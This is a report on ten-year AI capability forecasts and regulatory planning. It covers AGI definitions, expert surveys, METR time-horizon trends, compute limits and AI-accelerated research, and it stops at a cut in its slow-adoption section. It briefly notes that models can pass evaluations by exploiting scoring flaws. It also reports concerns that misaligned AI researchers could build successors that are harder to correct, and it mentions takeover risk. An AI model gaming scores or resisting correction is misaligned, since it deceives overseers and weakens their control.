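# Forecasting AI capabilities ten years ahead, and how regulators can plan when the forecasts disagree

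## What a ten-year AI forecast covers and why regulators need one

A ten-year AI forecast is an estimate of what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do a decade from now, how widely people will use it, or how much it will have changed society. A forecast made at the end of 2026 reaches to the mid-2030s. Credible forecasts for that period range from slightly better tools to machines that outperform experts at nearly all cognitive work. Regulators are writing rules now that will apply whichever outcome occurs.

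Lawmaking is slow compared with AI development. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, with its duties taking effect in stages over the following years. OpenAI released ChatGPT during this process, and the final text has a chapter on general-purpose models that the original proposal lacked. Laws also stay in force for a long time. Britain still prosecutes computer hackers under a 1990 act, and American rules on police access to stored email date from 1986.

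AI companies replace their models within months. In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026) reports that New York's attorney general set up a unit that month to enforce a state AI safety law that takes effect in January 2027. The state legislature had passed the bill in June 2025, several model generations earlier.

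A regulator who writes rules only for present systems is still making a forecast. For example, a regulator writing a rule for chatbots may assume that a person reads each answer before anything happens as a result. That assumption fails for an AI agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting with little human intervention. The regulator had forecast, probably without noticing, that AI would continue to resemble a chatbot.

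### Capability, deployment and social change

People who argue about when advanced AI will arrive are often predicting different events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the US policy research organisation RAND, separate three of them. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when widely used products and workflows include the capability. Social change begins when the capability measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states. (Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, drafted most of the RAND text. The human researchers directed the work, then checked and revised it, and they list false citations and overstated claims among the errors they had to correct.)

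A capability can exist for months before anyone outside the developer can use it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining research inside Anthropic. It found three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's staff were working with such models while the public had older ones.

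Most technical forecasts concern this first stage. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers grade AI output on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. They estimate that, if recent trends persist, the best models will complete most such tasks at a minimally sufficient standard with 88–97% success by 2030. A labour ministry cannot infer from that figure how many firms will hand the tasks over. Economists tend to forecast the later stages. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, reported on a survey about growth and employment. In its fastest scenarios, economic growth could reach levels not seen since the Second World War while a smaller share of people work.

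A computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labour effect until 2045" may both be right, in an example from Sarma and colleagues. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as able as a human across most work.) If a laboratory builds such a system in 2030, it still has to test it and put it on sale. Buyers have to settle who is liable for its mistakes, connect it to their records and reorganise jobs around it. The effect appears in national statistics only after many buyers have done this. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, so a fifteen-year gap would be fairly short by comparison.

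However, software spreads faster than electric motors did. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months. Highly capable systems might also help to install themselves. The two predictions can both be true, but someone who becomes more confident in the first has some reason to doubt the second.

*My AI Opinions*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, gives separate forecasts for AI capability and for diffusion, the spread of a capability from the laboratory into ordinary use across the economy. Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance of existing by 2034. He also sees a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after it becomes able to do 90% of them. The midpoints of the two forecasts can't strictly be added, but together they suggest that AI will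 be doing half of those jobs by around the mid-2040s. A reader who saw only "2034" would therefore expect the effects on employment too early.

Which stage matters depends on what the regulator wants to control. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous as soon as somebody can steal it, so security rules have to be timed to capability. Retraining programmes can be timed to changes in the labour market. The stage also determines how early the regulator must decide, because measures have a lead time between decision and effect. If a measure has a lead time of five years and has to work by 2045, the regulator must decide by 2040. If the same measure targets a capability that will exist in 2030, the regulator needed to decide in 2025.

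### Why the definition moves the date

AGI has no agreed definition. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to the wording of OpenAI's charter. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is a stricter term for systems that match or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Surveys of researchers usually use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). An older survey defined it as machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, while surveys by the research group AI Impacts define it as machines that do everything better and more cheaply than people. In this report, "very capable AI" is a looser label for AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans, excluding manual work such as plumbing.

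The wording of a question can move the forecast date by decades, even within a single survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One group estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, defined as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group estimated when full automation of labour would arrive, defined as the point at which, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and the team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation of labour.

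Those dates are 69 years apart, even though the two events look nearly identical. A job is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every job, or come close.

Sarma and colleagues account for the gap by treating full automation as a forecast that includes economic deployment. The questionnaire rules this out, because both questions carried the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap, but they note two differences in how they asked. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And respondents asked about full automation first had to estimate when four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, would be automated, and then think of an occupation likely to be among the last. Thinking about a job that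 is hard to automate may well lead people to give a later date, though the data do not isolate that effect.

The format of the question also matters, even when the definition stays the same. Researchers asked to name the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for fixed years put it 34 years away. The gap between the definitions in 2023 also appeared in a newer round, which AI Impacts fielded in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported that the two dates in that round were 2042 and 2098.

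If AGI is defined loosely enough, it already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 online poll in which 22.3% of 103 researchers said AGI exists, defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The sample is too small for the percentage to carry much weight. Still, a minister who hears "AGI is here" from one adviser and "not this century" from another should ask both what they mean by AGI before concluding that one of them is badly misinformed.

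### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Clearing up definitions removes some of the disagreement, but much remains. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and danger. Whether a regulator can plan around this disagreement depends on what kind of ignorance lies behind it.

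The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and have reliable odds for them. A motor insurer cannot tell which of its customers will crash next year, but it can estimate fairly well how many will and set a price. Under uncertainty, people know the possible outcomes but lack reliable odds. Someone who lends money to a friend for the first time knows that the friend will either repay it or not, but has no past cases from which to estimate the odds.

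Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Parents choosing a school for a five-year-old with the child's career in mind are in roughly this position. They may disagree about how the economy of 2045 will work, how likely a given profession is to survive, and whether a secure job matters more than an interesting one.

Experts disagree about whether more computing power and data will be enough to produce human-level AI, so they also disagree about how likely it is within ten years. Even if they agreed on the probabilities, people would still disagree about what to do, because a government official and a venture capitalist weigh security against innovation differently. Averaging the forecasts does not help much, because a planner who splits the difference between 2030 and 2100 will prepare for 2065, a date that neither forecaster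 expects.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) similarly states that uncertainty, unlike risk, is not reduced by more data or calculation. That seems too strong. Nobody can calculate the odds for 2036 today, but people will know much more in 2029, and a regulator can plan to use what they learn. The more serious worry in the meantime is that policy analysis built on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions when surprises are certain to come, as Lempert argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025).

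### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for better knowledge also has a drawback, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A technology is easy to change early in its life, when its effects are hard to foresee. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive.

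Collingridge's example was the motor car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission decided that the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads, a reasonable conclusion from what the commissioners could see. By the time congestion and exhaust fumes were obvious, people had built suburbs, factories and supply routes that depended on driving.

Across the three stages, a regulator has the most freedom when a capability exists in a few laboratories and the best evidence once society has reorganised around it. A good forecast would ease the dilemma by supplying some of that evidence early. Collingridge did not count on good forecasts, and advised decision-makers to favour choices whose errors they could detect and easily reverse. The appeal of this advice depends on how the consequences of acting too early compare with those of acting too late.

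### AI at the end of 2026

AI has already left Collingridge's early phase in some respects. Millions of people use it daily, and by February 2026 the best systems could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person around twelve hours. The Government Office for Science, which takes this figure from METR, does not extend it to other kinds of work. Even the best systems perform unevenly. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model and finds it intelligent but, in many ways, less useful than its predecessor (thezvi, *AI #197*). METR's November report estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, mostly because of help from AI. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times and that Anthropic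 blacked out most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Outsiders therefore have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). On 30 November he announced that each new Anthropic model would get six extra weeks of safety work, an arrangement the company will review in January (Dima, 2026, *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*, from an AFP dispatch).

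Observers of these same events give regulators three kinds of advice. Some expect very capable AI within ten years and want rules ready before it arrives. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) go further and expect that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Others think firms and institutions will take decades to absorb AI, which gives regulators time to respond to harms as they appear. A third group would look for measures that do acceptably well across many plausible futures, even if they are not the best choice in any of them, rather than base policy on a single forecast.

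## The case that very capable AI will probably arrive within ten years

People who expect very capable AI by the mid-2030s usually point out that AI systems have been completing longer and longer software tasks for several years. Even if this trend slowed to its earlier pace, well before 2036 they would be able to complete projects that take a person a year. AI systems have also begun to help with AI research, which could speed the trend up.

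### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measurements come from the non-profit METR. Its 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed grading an AI system by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not the time the AI spends on them, which is usually several times shorter than the person's.

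According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours.) The AI system then attempts each task six times, and software scores the results. Reviewers check suspicious runs because a system can sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

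METR then fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the logarithm of the task length. One way to write the curve is:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the horizon, t/h equals 1 and the chance of success is one half. If a system has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and β is 0.6, its chance of success is about 82% on a one-hour task and 30% on a 48-hour task. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it has an 80% chance of success, is only about 70 minutes.

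A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model may succeed consistently at some and fail consistently at others. METR found this pattern in GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to the model's horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, since each has complete instructions and a clear test of success. The people whom METR times are new to the project, so a two-hour horizon corresponds to what a new freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who already knew the code might need much less time.

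### The trend so far

METR's estimates for leading models have risen from minutes to many hours in about three years.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
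| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The values up to Opus 4.5 come from METR (2026), a January update that enlarged the test to 228 tasks. They are uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5, for example, runs from 2.8 to 12 hours. In March, METR corrected a fitting mistake, which lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%.

METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May, with a notice that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The suite had too few tasks that such a model could fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

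METR published harder tests on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

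The doubling time depends on the starting year. METR's January data give 196 days since 2019, which METR rounds to seven months. The figure is 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland settled on 4 and 4.5 months, respectively.

Growth may return to the slower rate. Part of the recent growth came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. Companies could increase spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing power.

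### Extrapolating the trend to 2036

The time the trend takes to reach a given task length is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target length to the starting length.

For example, a work month is about 167 hours, or 13.9 times the 12 hours that Opus 4.6 reached in February 2026. Reaching a work month would take 3.8 more doublings. That is about 15 months, until May 2027, if each doubling takes four months, or about 27 months, until spring 2028, if each takes seven.

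| Task length | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Work month (167 hours) | May 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Forty-year career (80,000 hours) | Spring 2030 | Mid-2033 |

Extending the seven-month trend to February 2036 gives a time horizon of about 870 work years, and extending the four-month trend gives more than six million. Nobody can time a person on an 870-year task. A large organisation could do that much work by dividing it among many people, but METR does not count work that splits easily into independent pieces as one long task. The time horizon will therefore stop being measurable long before the decade ends.

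The time horizon measure may already be losing its meaning for some kinds of work. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects 50% horizons of "years to decades" by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The same post puts the 90% horizon for those tasks at hours or days. A regulator who saw only one of these figures would badly misjudge what the system can do.

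Errors in the starting value have a fairly small effect on the forecast dates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which would shift the dates in the table by five months on the fast trend and eight on the slow one. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

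Another objection is that the same proportional increase in task length may be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI systems. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours. Some of the growth between GPT-4 and early 2025 may reflect progress through this easier range. However, the horizon's rise from one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to twelve with Opus 4.6 was entirely above that range, and it doubled about every three months over that period.

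### Whether the trend extends to ordinary work

An AI's time horizon on software tasks is, by itself, weak evidence of what it can do in law, management or medicine. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and finds similar exponential trends from very different starting points, although the data were often weaker. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

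Large gaps of this kind are compatible with the ten-year case if the growth rates are similar. If the horizon in some profession is 100 times shorter than in software, closing the gap takes 6.6 doublings, which is a little over two years on the fast trend and just under four on the slow one. AI would then reach year-long projects in that profession in late 2030 or spring 2034. The case fails if progress outside software is much slower, which is plausible where success is hard to check. Developers can reward a model automatically when its code passes a test, but they have no such test for whether it chose a good research direction.

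OpenAI's internal figures give some evidence about messier work. Its *Research acceleration* reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to these four percentages gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. These horizons are far below the benchmark results, but the doubling time is still only about five months. The calculation is rough, because it uses just two ranges of task length and OpenAI's staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

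Progress looks less impressive when models must succeed more reliably. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam points out that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He concludes that the gap between benchmark performance and real work is widening. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard for an employee.

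These results are strong evidence that AI can't yet do most office work. They are weaker evidence about 2036, because developers have ten more years to build systems that meet employers' standards. But if reliability keeps improving slowly, firms will have to check AI work closely for years, whatever the 50% horizon is.

### Growth in computing power

Believers in the trend can also cite growth in training compute as a cause. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train the leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. As compute rises, a model's errors in predicting text fall in a regular way, a pattern researchers call a scaling law.

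Sarma and colleagues treat compute as one of the few inputs to AI forecasts with predictive value. In their RAND review, they note that its growth depends on hardware economics and on large investments by companies that stand to lose money if they are wrong. A data centre under construction today is fairly good evidence of how much computing power will be available in two years.

Better software adds to the effect. If a new training method produces an equally capable model with half the computation, a company can get twice as much from its existing chips. Forecasters therefore often use "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the software.

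If training compute grew fourfold every year for ten years, it would increase about a million times, but limits on power, chips and data may well prevent that. Very capable AI could still arrive within ten years if the growth lasts until AI can do most cognitive work, or until AI can improve the software fast enough to make up for slower hardware growth.

### When AI speeds up AI research

If AI systems can do AI research, better systems will produce better research, which will produce better systems. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that, in some economic models, this process compresses many years of progress into months. Forecasters call such rapid progress a takeoff.

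Whether a takeoff happens depends on how quickly research gets harder. The researcher Tom Davidson has built several models of this process. In a simplified version, AI systems do all the research, and each doubling of the total research effort so far doubles the quality of AI software r times. Software that is twice as good also does research twice as fast, so each doubling of quality takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

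Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If r is 2, the next three take about 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months, and progress keeps accelerating. If r is 0.5, they take 12, 24 and 48 months, because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI can add research effort. If r is 1, every doubling takes six months.

Nobody knows r with much confidence. The calculation also assumes that research can speed up without more computers for experiments. Lifland and colleagues report that a toy model by Davidson predicts superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, in about a year. That result applies only if software improvements alone can sustain a takeoff.

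The main evidence that AI is already speeding up research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR based its estimate that the pace had doubled on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express reports. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae, but warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up.

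The result depends heavily on which models METR counts. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts METR's conclusion but acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could show one sudden jump followed by growth at the old rate; the acceleration becomes visible when unreleased models are included.

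OpenAI's data also suggest an increase well short of a doubling. On its internal version of the index, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is about a sixth faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the period since late 2024.

Employees report much larger effects. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. Its May review (METR, 2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

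Even an accurate figure for individuals would not apply to the whole company. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes coding 12 times as fast, the project goes only about 1.8 times as fast, because people still have to do the other half at the old speed.

The companies' reports from September 2026 show that the loop did not yet sustain itself. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the estimate. OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

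By November, OpenAI's researchers still said that people had come up with most of the key ideas behind the company's latest models. METR saw no major obstacle to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation.

### What the AI Futures Project expects

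The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group revised its forecasts several times in 2026, mostly to earlier dates.

The April forecast was for the arrival of an "Automated Coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he gave it a 50% chance of arriving, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's new task set and strong results from new models drove much of the change.

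By August, the AI Futures Project had become less willing to rely on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It therefore added forecasts based on company revenue and on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

The uplift forecast starts from Kokotajlo's estimate that AI made engineers twice as fast, an uplift of 2, which is a gain of 1 over working without AI. He expected an Automated Coder to correspond to an uplift of 20, a gain of 19, and estimated that the gain doubled every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, which puts the Automated Coder's forecast arrival about 21 months after August 2026, in spring 2028.

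All three methods gave similar dates, which somewhat encouraged the forecasters. But they admitted that they might have subconsciously chosen inputs that supported their existing views.

Lifland and colleagues made their largest revision because of METR's report on Anthropic. They calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. The revision led them to forecast 2027 for AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers, which they call a "Superhuman AI Researcher". They also give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will exist before 2028.

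The group checked the new forecast with several simple extrapolations. Most gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, while a version of the full model gave a median of February 2027. This agreement is less reassuring because several of the methods use Anthropic's data or its employees' estimates, so errors in those would affect several results at once. The group also published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors.

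Others who take short timelines seriously are more cautious. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that people are treating a possibility as the expected outcome.

The experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in April and May 2026, before METR's report, expected a much longer wait. Their median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives this century, with a 25% chance by 2039. The survey's demanding definition of AGI requires a commercial system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

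People who expect faster progress can point to another answer in the same survey. The median expert predicted that the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours. Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours in May, before the survey closed.

The claim that very capable AI will probably exist by 2036 is also much weaker than the AI Futures Project's forecast. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived five years later than the group expects, it would still arrive in 2032, so someone can doubt every date in the November update and still accept the claim.

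### How to plan if the forecast is right

Short timelines leave little time for ordinary lawmaking. The EU's AI Act took forty months from proposal to entry into force. A law proposed today that took as long would enter into force in April 2030, after most of the dates above. Sarma and colleagues accept that very early AGI could arrive before much institutional preparation is complete, but they regard this as "an argument for urgency".

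The practical advice is therefore to prepare for the early dates without depending on them. Mowshowitz says a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback if things take longer. A government that spent its entire AI safety budget in 2027, for instance, would have nothing left if dangerous systems arrived in 2031.

Many people who hold this view also want governments and companies to slow development to gain time. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies do not yet know how to make a Superhuman AI Researcher reliably pursue the intended goals. If a system with the wrong goals designed its successors, those successors could be more powerful and harder to correct. Lifland and colleagues also think that China could probably steal the training method, which would make a later slowdown harder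 to organise.

Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes that timescale as an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

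Slowing AI development has support inside the industry. In his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators and coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate internationally. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", also called for slower development in 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it.

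A slowdown would also be hard to enforce without information that companies keep secret. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR could judge this only because Anthropic had shared private data.

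ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the company's redactions. He wrote that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. Regulators could avoid this problem if they had a legal right to inspect the data in confidence. Without that right, they would see the evidence only when a company chose to share it.

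## The case that AI's effects will take decades

People who expect AI's effects to take decades usually make one of two claims. Some think AI capabilities will soon improve more slowly, because current methods have a ceiling or because developers will run short of electricity, chips, data or money. Others think AI will spread slowly through the economy however fast its capabilities improve. The results of 2026 have weakened the first claim considerably and the second much less.

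### Whether current methods have a ceiling

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for many years, is the best-known critic of the idea that large language models can reach human-level intelligence. These models write their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. LeCun has argued that if each token has a small chance e of sending the answer irrecoverably wrong, an n-token answer has a (1 − e)^n chance of being right. If e is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer would be right 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer almost never.

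The formula assumes that a model cannot recover from a mistake. Current models often can, because they run their code, read the error message and try again. LeCun's other main objection, that a system learns too little about the physical world from text to plan in it, has held up better. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, lists physical tasks, continual learning and unfamiliar problems among the areas where AI still lagged behind people in October 2025.

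Researchers also disagree about how much models reason and how much they recombine what they have memorised. If models mostly recombine, capabilities could reach a level that more computing power would not raise at a reasonable cost. Demonstrations rarely settle the question. In May 2026, for example, Google announced that a few dozen of its agents had built an operating system for $917. Kapoor and Narayanan, in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, pointed out that students often write simple operating systems and post them online. Google had released neither the agents' code nor the logs, so nobody outside Google could check how much the agents had copied. Kapoor and Narayanan still accepted the run as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

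Hobbs and colleagues describe four scenarios for 2030 without giving them probabilities. In the most pessimistic, capabilities stay roughly where they were in October 2025. This has not happened. METR's 50% time horizon for the best models at least quadrupled between August 2025 and April 2026. In the next scenario, progress slows, and by 2030 AI can do well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. In 2026, the best models could already do such software tasks about half the time. But the best 80% horizon was only about three hours, so someone who cares mainly about reliability could find the slower scenario believable.

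### Whether developers will run short of inputs

Progress could also slow even if the methods have no flaws. Training compute cannot keep growing rapidly indefinitely, and neither can training data, which Hobbs and colleagues estimate has grown 2.6-fold a year since 2010. Either kind of growth could end before AI becomes very capable.

Money is the easiest limit to calculate. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle made about $448 billion of capital investments in 2025. That is about 1.5% of American GDP. If this spending grew by half every year, it would equal today's American GDP in a little over ten years. Investment therefore cannot keep growing that fast until the mid-2030s unless AI makes the economy much larger.

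Electricity may become scarce sooner, because power stations and grid connections take years to build. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect AI's share of American electricity use to rise from about 1% in 2024 to 4% in 2030, or 7.4% if AI progresses rapidly. At today's consumption, 4% is roughly what 18 large nuclear reactors produce running continuously.

AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processors running. Three companies make nearly all of it. One of them, SK Hynix, said in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire memory output for 2026. A shortage like this can slow developers for a few years, but it is unlikely to last ten, because high prices encourage manufacturers to build more plants.

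The supply of human writing is harder to expand. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public text was about 300 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens that year. If the amount used for training grows 2.6-fold a year, a model would need the whole stock in 2027. Developers can use models to generate training material or rely more on reinforcement learning, but both work best where a computer can check the answer.

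Epoch AI concluded in 2024, after examining several of these limits together, that power and chip production would limit training first. It also found that developers could still do a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially in METR's November tests, so these limits have not stopped progress yet. They are a good reason to doubt that the trend will continue unbroken until 2036, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI will become very capable by then, because on the faster forecasts it needs only a few more years of growth.

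### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-developed case for slow effects doesn't depend on any of these limits. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy even if the underlying methods improve arbitrarily fast. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor.

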